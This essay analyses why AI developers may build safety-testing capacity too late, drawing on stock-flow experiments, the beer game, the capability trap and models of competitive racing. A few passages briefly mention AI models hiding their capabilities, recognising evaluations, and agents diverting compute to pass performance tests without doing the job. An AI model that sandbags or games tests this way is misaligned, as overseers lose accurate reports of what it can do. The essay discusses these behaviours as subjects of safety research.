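However, results on the verbal questions may overstate people's ability. Before each one, Fischer and Degen asked what happens to the stock when the inflow is larger than, smaller than or equal to the outflow, which is a strong hint. Fischer and Gonzalez's new questions split the graph close to the point where the lines cross, so people no longer had to find that point. With only three options, someone guessing would also be right a third of the time.

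Most people probably know that a bath fills when more water runs in than out, but fail to apply this when they have to work out the flows from data. Managers mostly work from data, so the criticism is only partly reassuring. But managers can usually count the stock directly. For example, they don't need to infer a team's size from three years of hiring and resignation figures. Stock-flow failure should matter most when people have to predict a stock or can't observe it.

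### Whether understanding accumulation helps people manage a stock

In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker tested whether people who do badly on bathtub puzzles also manage inventories badly. The participants, 79 business students in Germany, first ran a simulated factory that made pump parts, deciding each week for 26 weeks how many to start producing. Production took three weeks. They then took a test of five accumulation problems, including a bathtub problem and a version of the department store problem.

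The students averaged 49% on the test, and many managed the factory poorly. Of the 72 with usable results, 33 had higher costs than a manager who each week produced whatever customers had ordered that week. Twenty-seven would have done better by starting 1,000 parts every week and stopping near the end.

Students with higher test scores had lower costs, but the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in costs. When Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and grades in economics and business courses, the effect of the test score was no longer statistically significant. That analysis included only 63 students, and their test scores were related to both intelligence and grades, so the data can't separate the three influences very well. Understanding accumulation could still have a small effect.

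This is a reason to treat stock-flow failure and neglect of the supply line as separate errors. A person can solve the bathtub problem and still forget what they ordered last month, so teaching managers about stocks and flows might do little to make them order on time.

### Hiring people who are not useful yet

Managers need time to find and hire someone, and the new employee then needs time to learn the job. *Coping with staffing delays in software project management* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Bosley, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which people managed a simulated software project with both delays.

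New staff can also reduce output at first, so hiring to close a gap can initially widen it, as in Sterman's investment game. Suppose a team of ten hires eight people, and each new person takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time for three months while producing nothing. The team's output drops to the work of eight people for those three months, then rises to the work of eighteen. The team makes up the lost work almost four months after the new people arrive. If the deadline is sooner than that, hiring makes the project later.

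Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, used a computer model of software development to estimate that the rates at which people left, arrived and learned the job could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. No human managers took part, so these figures measure the effect of the delays but not whether anyone overlooks them.

Kishore Sengupta and Luk Van Wassenhove of INSEAD, a business school, watched real managers run simulated projects. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *experience trap*, a common mistake was to stick to the original goal or budget until conditions changed, and then add staff without allowing for the time it takes to hire and train them. The projects finished late and over budget. After getting feedback, many managers ran the simulation again and made the same mistakes.

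This experiment is the closest match to late spending on specialist staff, and the managers were experienced. But a manager whose project is already in trouble may know that new staff will take months to become productive and still see no better option than hiring. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to record when managers expected their new staff to become productive.

### Reindeer and fish

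Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian researcher, studied natural resources that people tend to overuse. The standard explanation for overuse is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user takes too much because restraint would leave more for the others. Moxnes removed this motive in his experiments by giving each player sole control of the resource.

In Moxnes, *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, 48 people set the size of the reindeer herd in a Norwegian district where earlier herds had overgrazed the lichen. Regrowth adds to the stock of lichen, and grazing depletes it. The stock recovers only if the lichen grows faster than the reindeer eat it, so a small cut in the herd merely slows the decline. The best plan was to cut the herd sharply at the start and let it grow again once the lichen had recovered.

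Every player kept too many reindeer. On average they earned 29% of the best possible long-run income, and half of them earned less than 10%. Those who did better seem to have cut the herd about a year and a half after the lichen began to shrink. This almost purely reactive management fails here because grazing that the lichen could once have survived becomes too heavy as the lichen shrinks.

Moxnes gave half of the players exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. These players earned an average of 509 million Norwegian kroner, only 43% of the best possible result, while the others averaged 175 million. The figures, which players could use directly in their decisions, helped much more than a description of how the lichen system worked, which had no significant effect.

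Letting players experiment might work better still. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* describes a repeat of Moxnes's reindeer studies in which players could explore lichen growth in a small interactive program. Initial results suggest this reduced mistakes from the first attempt.

Moxnes's second setting was a fishery. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fishing industry, each managed a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Each had exclusive rights to their stock, yet they built fleets that were 60% too large on average. According to Strohhecker, 74% of participants overinvested.

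Competition between fishermen would also produce too many boats, so someone who looked only at the size of the fleets in the fishery experiment could easily and wrongly blame competition. The reverse mistake is equally possible, since competition in a real industry may produce a pattern that fits misjudged delays. The problem of direction also recurs here, because the players invested too much in boats. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people misjudge slow systems, but it doesn't show that they typically build too little.

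### Waiting for the climate to respond

Sterman and Booth Sweeney used accumulation to explain why people who worry about climate change may still be willing to wait. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, and at the time of their studies people were emitting it about twice as fast as natural processes removed it. If removal is five units a year and countries cut emissions from ten units to eight, the stock still grows by three units a year. It stops growing only when emissions fall to the rate of removal.

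Most participants in these experiments thought that holding emissions near current levels would stabilize the climate. Sterman noted that the mistake was widespread even when participants were told that emissions were double the rate of removal. openDemocracy described one such study in which two-thirds of participants also believed that global temperature responds immediately to changes in emissions.

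Waiting makes sense to someone who believes this. If the temperature responded at once, governments could wait until the damage was obvious and then stop it. With long delays, much of the damage is already on its way by the time anyone sees it. Believing that a system responds quickly can therefore lead people to act too late, even if they never order too much.

The experiments show that people hold beliefs that would justify waiting. They don't show that these beliefs cause most of the opposition to climate policy, because people may also object to the cost or doubt the forecasts. The format of the questions also matters, as 70% of Fischer and Degen's participants correctly answered a verbal question about emissions.

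*Challenges for sustainability* (2023) treats "wait and see" as a rule of thumb that people apply to many kinds of slow-moving resources. In a laboratory experiment, players managed resources more sustainably when an expert advised them to act early. Most of the benefit disappeared when they also heard misleading advice to wait.

### The capability trap

Two models based on studies of real companies explain more directly why capacity might stay too small. Nelson Repenning, also of MIT, and Sterman set out the first in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001). They had studied efforts to improve manufacturing and product development at industrial companies, where managers often dropped methods that worked.

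A team that falls short of its target can work harder, or it can spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. Working harder raises output immediately, while improvement takes hours away from production and raises output only after a delay. Managers under pressure therefore tend to cut improvement first, and this appears to succeed because equipment and skills take a while to deteriorate.

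Suppose a worker makes ten parts an hour and spends 35 hours a week on production and five on upkeep, which keeps the machines in good condition. Output is 350 parts a week. If the worker stops doing upkeep, output rises to 400. But if the neglected machines then lose 2% of their productivity each month, output drops below 350 in the seventh month and keeps falling. The manager faces a bigger shortfall and has even less time for repairs. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

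It is hard to learn from the effects of skipping upkeep, because the benefit is immediate and the harm appears months later. Managers who see output rise when they apply pressure may conclude that their staff had been slacking, and apply more. As the article's title suggests, people who prevent breakdowns get little recognition, while those who fix them in a crisis are easy to notice and reward.

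A manager can fall into the trap while fully understanding it. Someone whose bonus depends on this quarter's output, or who expects to have changed jobs by the seventh month, may skip upkeep knowing what will follow. So the fact that a company is in the trap doesn't prove that its managers overlooked the delay.

### When the shortage disappears from view

In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (2001), Rogelio Oliva and Sterman studied a centre that handled loans for customers of a large British bank. They combined interviews and observation with the bank's records to build a model of how staff coped with too much work.

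When work piled up, staff could work longer hours or spend less time on each customer. Overtime is tiring and shows up in the accounts, whereas a shorter conversation has no immediate cost to the bank and is hard for managers to detect. Staff gave each customer less time, and after a while the shorter time became the standard. Oliva and Sterman found that the standard fell during busy periods but recovered little in quiet ones.

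Suppose 100 customers a day each need 30 minutes, which comes to 50 hours of work, but the staff can provide only 40. They get through everyone by spending 24 minutes on each. If managers then use 24 minutes to calculate how many people they need, they will get 40 hours, see no shortage and hire nobody, even though the centre is still ten hours a day short of providing the service it used to. The same could happen to a team that tests AI models, if it came to treat a hurried test as a normal one.

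This mechanism leads to too little capacity, unlike the overordering in the beer game. Even managers who accounted perfectly for the supply line, tracking every recruit in training and knowing how long training takes, would still hire too few people because they had underestimated the need. To see the gap, they would have to compare current service with a fixed standard or look at what happened to the loans afterward.

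Oliva and Sterman's evidence comes from a single lending centre, so it can't show how common the pattern is. The bank tried some of the policies they recommended, with partial success.

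## The view that AI developers overlook how long safety capacity takes to build

An AI developer could end up with too little testing and monitoring capacity even if its managers care about safety and have money to spend. Suppose they check whether their current staff and tests can handle each new model, and hire people or commission tests if not. Sterman pointed out that this kind of approach works for hammering in a nail, because each blow takes effect at once and you can see whether the nail needs another. But if new capacity takes nine months to build, by the time managers see a gap, they should already have been working on it for months.

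In much of the work at a software company, engineers change a program, run it and see the result within minutes. That experience may lead managers to underestimate how long it takes to assemble a team that can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

This view could be right even if managers know how long safety capacity takes to build. In the beer game, a supply chain simulation, players overlooked orders they had placed but not yet received, even after they were told the best ordering rule.

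### The ordering rule at an AI developer

Each part of the rule that Sterman fitted to the beer game has a counterpart at a developer.

| Part of the rule | At an AI developer | What makes it hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stock ($S$) | Trained evaluators, tests that still give useful results, monitors that work on current models | Tests lose their value while remaining on the list |
| Supply line ($SL$) | Hires in training, tests under construction | Different teams hold different parts of it |
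| Expected losses ($L$) | Tests that stronger models make useless, staff who leave | They depend on how good the next model is |
| Target ($S'$) | The capacity managers want, plus an allowance for work in progress | Nobody agrees on how much is enough |
| Order ($O$) | Job offers, newly commissioned tests | Some tests fail their quality checks and never arrive |

METR's position in early 2026 shows how quickly an organization can lose safety capacity. METR was running short of hard tasks, and it had also lost a method, the controlled trials it used to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In the follow-up study, some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain work because they expected AI to speed that work up, and METR concluded that the trial design was no longer reliable. METR was hiring heavily at the time, so its supply line included staff as well as tasks.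 It was also considering realistic simulations for testing models that can tell when they are being evaluated, but these were not yet part of the supply line because METR didn't know whether they were feasible.

Losses determine how much work a developer needs to have in progress. Suppose a developer has 100 useful tests, stronger models make ten of them useless every month, and a new test takes nine months to build. To maintain 100 useful tests, the developer needs 10 × 9 = 90 under construction. If it starts with none under construction and orders a replacement each time a test stops being useful, it will fall to ten useful tests after nine months and stay there.

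This developer's capacity comes late because it aims for too small a supply line, not because it has forgotten the supply line. The beer game players seem to have made the same mistake, aiming for about half as much beer on order as they needed.

Sterman also called it "not credible" that individual managers in real firms forget what they have on order. Sterman thought a more likely problem was that many competing firms each hold part of an industry's supply line and none of them knows the total. Firms in commercial construction and machine tools face long delays and have poor information about each other's plans, and both industries are prone to booms and busts. Something similar could happen inside an AI developer if one team tracks recruits, another builds tests and a third deals with outside evaluators. That would be a record-keeping problem as much as a psychological one, and a shared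 list of work in progress might fix it.

### Who argues from lead times

The best-developed argument of this kind concerns governments. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the capacity to regulate competently later. They argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

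They want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, to have a reserve for emergencies. They would also accept a lot of waste. If AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, they argue, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth the money.

Winter and Bullock want governments to act early on things that are slow to build and cheap to leave unused, but to wait on decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, they recommend that federal law override state AI laws in response to problems rather than in anticipation of them. A broad federal ban on state rules would be hard to undo because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023).

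They also think people have trouble accepting what exponential growth implies. They cite epidemiologists who in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, and the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or decline, even as the industry grew by about 25% a year. Like Cotra's forecast, these are mistakes about the speed of growth rather than about delays.

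The essay has a few gaps as evidence about AI developers. Winter and Bullock assert that lead times are long but don't measure any. They also attribute governments' hiring problems to low pay, outdated procedures and a lack of urgency. Only the lack of urgency could be a symptom of delay-blindness, and low pay doesn't hold back a developer that offers very high salaries.

Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, made an earlier version of the argument about the supply of researchers. In a hypothetical example, someone spends two years developing a local group's activities, two years expanding the group and five years running it. Members then take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of useful work, for a total of 19 years.

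The 19-year total is a bit misleading as a lead time because it runs until the last members finish. Someone who joins when the expanded group opens in year four could be doing useful research by year nine. Commenters also disputed the numbers. One had the impression that many leading safety researchers had become productive within about a year. Another replied that if advanced AI was close, the best time to recruit students had already passed. A developer can also hire people who are already trained, but if every developer does this, they mostly move the same people around.

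Researchers in accident prevention noticed the general problem before the current AI boom. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a pattern in which better technology leads to further advances, and understanding of its dangers falls further behind as the pace increases. They recommend investing in that understanding and in tools for studying complex systems.

People have also built computer models of AI governance with delays at every step from harm to public concern to regulation. These models can show what a set of assumptions implies. But if a modeller chooses the delays by judgement, the output can't be evidence that the delays are real, let alone that anyone overlooks them.

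### When the need keeps doubling

Ignoring the supply line has different consequences in AI development than in the beer game, because customer demand in the game rose once and then stayed constant, whereas AI models keep improving.

Suppose a developer's need for evaluation capacity doubles every 3.6 months, the doubling time METR most recently found for time horizons. This rate is only illustrative, because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily take twice as much capacity to test. New capacity arrives nine months after managers order it, and no capacity is lost. Each month, managers order an amount equal to the gap they perceive.

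Need $N$ doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows at a rate $g = \ln 2 / 3.6 \approx 0.193$ per month. The correction speed $\alpha$ is 1 per month, and the lead time $\tau$ is 9 months. Need nine months ago was therefore $e^{-g\tau} \approx 0.177$ times what it is today.

The first manager wants enough capacity for today's need and counts everything on order. Call the stock and the supply line together $P$. With no losses, $P$ grows only through new orders, which are $\alpha(N - P)$ a month. Once growth is steady, $P$ must also grow at the rate $g$, so $gP = \alpha(N - P)$ and $P$ is $\alpha/(\alpha + g)$, or 84%, of need. But only what the manager had ordered by nine months ago has arrived, and need was much smaller then. The share of today's need that the manager can meet is

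$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\alpha e^{-g\tau}}{\alpha + g} = \frac{0.177}{1.193} \approx 15\%$$

The second manager has the same target but forgets every order until it arrives, so orders are $\alpha(N - S)$ a month. The capacity that arrives today comes from orders nine months ago, when everything was smaller by the factor $e^{-g\tau}$. Those arrivals have to make the stock grow at the rate $g$, so $gS = \alpha e^{-g\tau}(N - S)$ and

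$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{\alpha e^{-g\tau}}{g + \alpha e^{-g\tau}} = \frac{0.177}{0.369} \approx 48\%$$

The forgetful manager therefore has more than three times as much capacity as the careful one. Forgetting leads the manager to order several times for the same gap, and by the time the duplicates arrive, need has grown enough to use them. Neither manager forecasts, and the duplicate orders partly make up for that. A manager with the average supply-line weight from Sterman's beer game, 0.34, would fall in between, at 27%.

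A third manager bases orders on the need nine months ahead and adds the amount by which that need grows each month. This manager meets 100% of need. Without the monthly addition, the figure would fall to 84%, because need would keep rising as the manager tried to catch up.

A simulation that starts with capacity equal to need gives the same results and also shows how each manager's capacity changes over time. The careful manager's capacity falls to 15% of need within a year and stays there. The forgetful manager's capacity falls to 18% in month nine, climbs to 64% in month 23, falls back to 40% around month 36 and then swings less and less around 48%. If the third manager starts forecasting only when growth begins, capacity also falls to 18% in month nine, because no new capacity can arrive sooner, but it recovers to 98% by month 12.

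Ignoring the supply line helps this much only when need grows quickly. If need doubles once a year instead, the careful manager meets 56% of it. The forgetful manager passes 100% in month 16 and overshoots much like a player in the beer game, reaching 1.8 times the necessary capacity by month 25. With these settings, the swings shrink relative to need only if need doubles faster than about every five months.

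The best-known result of the beer game doesn't predict that developers will spend too late. When need grows quickly, a manager who ignores the supply line has a smaller capacity shortage than one who counts all of it. When need grows slowly, that manager eventually has too much capacity. Managers spend too late because they fail to forecast how much capacity they will need by the time it is ready. The most direct experimental evidence on this comes from the climate studies, in which many people assumed that a slow system would respond at once. There is also weaker evidence that beer game players underestimated the wait.

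Partial forecasts help, but less than one might hope. Suppose one manager underestimates the lead time by the same proportion as the beer game players seem to have, and so plans 4.7 months ahead instead of nine. Another knows the lead time is nine months but assumes need will keep growing by the same amount each month as it does today. The next table compares these two managers with the others and shows how much capacity each would end up with if need suddenly stopped growing and they couldn't cancel any orders.

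| What the manager orders for | Share of need met during growth | Final capacity if growth stops unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| Today's need, counting the supply line | 15% | 100% of need |
| Today's need, ignoring the supply line | 48% | 380% |
| Need 4.7 months ahead | 44% | 250% |
| Need nine months ahead, on a straight line | 48% | 270% |
| Need nine months ahead, correctly forecast | 100% | 570% |

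The mistakes in the second, third and fourth rows each leave a developer with a little under half of the safety capacity it needs. The second and third are forms of delay-blindness, but the fourth is a mistake about the speed of progress. An outsider who counted evaluators and tests could hardly tell which mistake a developer had made. The outsider would have to find out how long managers had expected the work to take and how capable they had expected the models to be when it was finished.

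### Overshoot when growth stops

The last column of the table shows that the best forecaster ends up with the most unused capacity if progress stops without warning, because this manager always has several times today's need on order. Planning ahead can therefore lead to waste even when a developer understands lead times perfectly, so finding a developer with too many evaluators wouldn't prove that anyone had forgotten about the supply line.

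Their behavior after growth stops is more revealing. The forecaster sees that too much is already on order and stops ordering at once. The forgetful manager still sees a shortage, because less than half of the necessary capacity has arrived, and keeps ordering for almost four months. Everything arrives within another nine months, leaving capacity at nearly four times the need. If developers kept hiring after need had levelled off, with a large intake already in training, that would be good evidence for the beer game's error, while a hiring freeze that started as soon as progress slowed would count against it.

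In practice, overshoot would probably be smaller than in this example, because staff leave, companies can withdraw job offers or move people to other work, and old tests become useless. There could also be too many tests of one kind while the total remains too small. For example, several organisations might notice a shortage of hard cybersecurity tests at the same time and each start building some without knowing about the others. Many of their tests would overlap, while nobody would have built tests for a different danger. That would be closer to the problem of scattered information that Sterman described in real industries.

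### Standards that fall without an alarm

All of these managers know how much capacity the models require. At the bank lending centre, by contrast, managers gradually came to treat hurried service as the standard for judging how many staff they needed.

Suppose the forgetful manager likewise gets used to meeting 48% of need. Because no disaster has followed, the manager decides that this much testing is enough and makes it the new target. The same ordering habits then deliver 48% of the lower target, which is 23% of the original need. If the manager lowers the target again, the figure falls to 11%. The manager's reports would not show this decline if they measured coverage against the current target, because coverage would be 48% every time. Even a manager who forecast perfectly but halved the target would report 100% coverage while meeting half the original need.

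Marais and Leveson describe how this happens in industries with dangerous technology. Safety programmes cost money immediately but take a while to show results, so managers under pressure are tempted to lower the goals, and may even see this as an improvement. They can also keep the goals but repeatedly postpone the deadline, which has much the same effect.

Their main example is NASA. After a launch pad fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, the agency set up one of the best safety programmes of its time. Nearly two decades later, the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that the programme had become less effective. After declaring the shuttle operational, NASA had cut staff functions from several of its safety organisations or reorganised them, apparently because people thought routine flights needed less checking. Accidents don't become more frequent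 immediately after an organisation cuts back on safety, so for a time the cuts seem justified.

Counting incidents may not reveal the problem either, because people decide whether to report them. Reports of near-collisions tripled when the US aviation regulator promised not to prosecute pilots who reported them, then fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the promise. An AI developer's record could likewise look reassuring because its staff expect trouble for reporting problems.

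Marais and Leveson call their set of patterns preliminary, and they illustrate it with past accidents. Their examples don't show how many organisations relax their standards and never have an accident, or relax them because the old ones were excessive.

If standards are slipping at AI developers, evaluators should be spending less time on each model, or accepting weaker evidence, while the company reports that it has met its requirements. Shorter tests alone don't show this, because automation can make a test both faster and better. A fairer check would be to run an earlier model's full procedure on a new model and see whether it finds anything the shorter procedure missed. Marais and Leveson recommend tying safety goals to an outside standard, which makes it harder to lower them quietly.

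### Teams that never catch up

The capability trap predicts a lasting shortage. It requires only that evaluators split their time between testing the current model and doing work that makes later testing easier, such as maintaining software, training colleagues and replacing weak tests.

A hypothetical evaluation team has 100 person-weeks each quarter. Testing takes 80 and upkeep takes the other 20, which is just enough to keep the work from slowing down. For every ten person-weeks of upkeep the team misses, testing takes 5% longer the next quarter. The company then adds one extra release, which takes up all 20 person-weeks meant for upkeep in one quarter.

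In the second quarter, testing takes 88 person-weeks and leaves only 12 for upkeep. Testing takes about 92 in the third quarter and 97 in the fourth. In the fifth, a year after the busy quarter, it takes 105, so the team can no longer finish its tests. If the team had started with 110 person-weeks, it could have done ten person-weeks of upkeep even during the extra release. Testing would have taken 84 in the following quarter, leaving 26 for upkeep, and the team would have recovered.

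Repenning and Sterman point out that the same process can also help a team, because better methods save time that it can use to improve its methods further. In the companies that succeeded, leaders often deliberately reserved the saved time for such improvements. Many other companies made some early improvements and then cut staff or raised their targets, and progress stalled.

They found that simple improvements, such as getting more usable output from a machine, took a few months to produce results, while improvements to complex work such as product development could take several years. Evaluating AI models is probably closer to product development, since each new model can require different tests. If so, managers have to give up staff time now for benefits that may arrive several models later. The evidence comes from industries such as car manufacturing, semiconductors and chemicals. *The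 Capability Trap* also applies the idea to cases such as the US health care system and the collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis, so the mechanism isn't specific to factories. However, none of these studies covered AI evaluation.

A team in the capability trap could have a growing budget and still fall behind, if all of the new money went to getting the next model through its tests. The clearest sign of the trap would be that time for upkeep falls during busy releases and doesn't recover afterward. A trapped team would also still be short of capacity if AI progress slowed down, because its existing work would keep taking longer. In the doubling example, by contrast, every manager eventually has enough capacity once need stops growing, even the one who had been meeting only 15% of it.

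## The view that competition makes developers wait

Managers who know exactly how long a safety test takes to build may still start building it late. Starting on time takes engineers and computing power away from the next model, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A test that prevents a cyberattack mostly helps the people who would have been attacked. It also helps rivals, since an accident with one company's model can turn customers and regulators against all developers. If the work delays a release, rivals win customers in the meantime.

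As *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) pointed out, this argument requires only that the money spent on safety would speed up development more if the company spent it on something else. Safety work may still be useful to the developer.

People who run AI companies describe their situation in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether to pause AI development if every competitor would pause too. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also preferred a joint pause but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives have a reason to blame their rivals for their own haste, so these statements are weak evidence about what drives them.

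### Two developers who both know the lead time

Suppose developers A and B each plan to release a model in month 12. Both know that the tests for it take exactly nine months to build, so work has to start by month 3. But the engineers who could build the tests are busy with the model, and moving them to the tests in month 3 would delay its release by a month. If a developer waits until month 12 to move them, the tests will be finished in month 21, and the public will use the model for nine months without them.

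The two developers compete for sales worth $1 billion. They split the sales equally if they release together, and a one-month lead changes the split to 60–40. A developer that starts late has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An accident costs each developer $300 million, whoever caused it, because customers lose trust in the whole industry. It costs everyone else $900 million. By starting late, a developer therefore costs itself an average of $30 million and its rival another $30 million.

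The table shows what each developer can expect to earn, in millions of dollars.

| | B starts in month 3 | B starts in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A starts in month 3 | A 500, B 500 | A 370, B 570 |
| A starts in month 12 | A 570, B 370 | A 440, B 440 |

Each company earns $70 million more by starting late, whatever the other does, so both start in month 12 and earn $440 million each. They would have earned $500 million each if both had started in month 3. People outside the two companies lose an average of $180 million.

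Neither developer has misjudged a delay. Managers who believed that tests took no time to build would also have started in month 12, so an outsider can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

The result depends on the numbers. In this example, a one-month lead is worth $100 million, over three times what a late start costs the developer in expected accident losses. If a one-month lead were worth only $20 million, both developers would start on time without anyone making them.

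### A race in which safety competes with speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of this problem in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a contest between firms that differ in capability and choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a firm down, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. The pressure to cut precautions depends on how much a firm minds losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity. Enmity ranges from zero, where a firm values a rival's safe success as much as its own and so has no reason to cut precautions, to a maximum where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

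Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, added limited resources and a varying number of competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but reduces the risk that AGI ends in "doom" (the model's term).

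The first firm to build AGI gains a great deal, provided doom doesn't follow. Doom harms every firm, including those that lost the race or never entered it. In equilibrium, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in the way that is best for itself, given what the others are doing. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

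When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if anyone succeeds. In a made-up example, suppose the winner gains 10, every firm loses 20 if AGI ends in doom, and the chance of doom is 40%. With five equal firms, each can expect 0.6 × 10 ÷ 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.8. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but still faces the risk of doom, so it can expect −8 if the others carry on as before. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

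Restricting resources, such as access to computing power, always slows the race in this model. But when there are few firms, it can also make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. For example, two firms might each have 100 units of resources and devote 70 to speed and 30 to safety. A limit then cuts each firm to 80 units. Because each still worries about the other, it reduces speed only to 60, which leaves 20 for safety. Above the critical number of firms, restricting resources reduces the danger instead. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and speed.

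The firms in this model choose only once how to divide their resources, and safety spending has no lead time, so the model explains why firms might spend too little on safety but not why they would spend late. The two-firm example explains late spending by assuming that the same engineers become free after the release. A developer under constant pressure might never free them, and its safety capacity would then stay too small.

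### How much of the harm a developer bears

A company that paid for all the harm it caused would have much less reason to wait. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) separates the losses that firms bear from those they don't. The firms in the paper use AI agents rather than develop them. An agent may divert some of its firm's computing capacity to a task the owner doesn't want, such as passing a performance test without doing the job.

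The owner bears the lost output. Diversion across the economy also raises the probability of an event that destroys part of everyone's output, including the owner's. But each firm is so small that its own agents barely affect that probability. The owner therefore ignores the extra risk its agents create for everyone else, and can install more AI capacity than is good for society.

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. But people could be better off if all firms together moved a little money from AI capacity to verification. This result is theoretical, and when Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from the common risk, at least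 for now.

A leading AI developer is not a tiny firm, and it can noticeably change the risk to everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a few large laboratories that choose how fast to develop. Slowing down by a month gives safety research more time and can reduce the danger. Call the resulting reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard $V$. A laboratory that is racing accepts the extra month only if

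$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories and $r$ is the monthly cost of receiving profits later. The prize for commercial leadership is a fraction $\pi$ of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it. If a rule slows all laboratories equally, none falls behind the others, so the extra month is worthwhile whenever $V \ge r$.

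With three laboratories, Gan uses 0.25% for $r$, 0.075 for $\kappa$ and one half for $\pi$. A common rule accepts any month of delay that reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 8.25 points, 33 times as much. Half a point of the 8-point difference arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

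Gan assumed how fast the laboratories race and then chose $\kappa$ to produce that speed, so the large role of competition in these figures mostly comes from that assumption and isn't evidence that competition is really that powerful. The formula is more useful for showing which conditions would weaken competitive pressure, such as a smaller prize or a market where being first matters less.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further by modeling rivals that race as if the catastrophe didn't exist, however large it is, because the shared loss cancels out of their decisions. This makes sense if a firm expects the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back. But the model also assumes that the winner takes everything. A developer that can reduce the danger itself, or that can accept second place, has more reason to be careful.

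### What should change a developer's timing

If competition is the main cause, developers should start safety work earlier when doing so sets them back less against rivals. Suppose B falls six months behind, and leads of more than three months bring no further sales. A can then start its tests on time without losing customers and avoid the $30 million expected loss. A should be more likely to shorten or postpone its tests when a rival is about to release. A manager who simply overlooks delays would have no particular reason to do either.

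Liability should matter too. If the developer that caused an accident had to pay the $900 million that the accident costs everyone else, starting late would cost the developer $120 million on average and gain it only $100 million, so both developers would start on time. Liability would also make managers who overlook delays want more tests, but they would still start them in month 12. Researchers would therefore need to look at when the work began, as well as how much the company spent, to tell the two explanations apart.

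A shared rule should have a similar effect if it is binding. Both developers in the example earn $60 million more if a rule makes both start in month 3, so both should welcome it. Bueno de Mesquita said in the Harris School's account that companies may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other leading American AI firms soon voiced support. This fits the competition view, but it would also fit the critics' suspicion that established companies want rules to protect their profits from newcomers.

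Voluntary promises should do much less. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

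Laboratories can offset some of the effect of a binding rule on safety spending by doing more capability research. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the laboratories increased their share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed. The 75% starting figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so only the comparison between the two rules means much.

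Better information about lead times should change very little. Both developers in the example already know that tests take nine months, so telling them again wouldn't change any number in the table. A way to build tests without delaying the release would help. If starting on time delayed a developer's release by one week instead of a month, the developer would give up about $23 million in sales to avoid an expected loss of $30 million, so both developers would start on time.

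If managers didn't respond to information, that wouldn't prove that competition was making them wait, because beer game players mostly kept neglecting their outstanding orders even after researchers told them the best rule. A strong response would be more informative, because it would show that the managers had been free to start earlier. A company could also try planning software that schedules test-building automatically. Managers who had merely lost track of lead times should be glad to follow the schedule, while those worried about a rival should keep overriding it.

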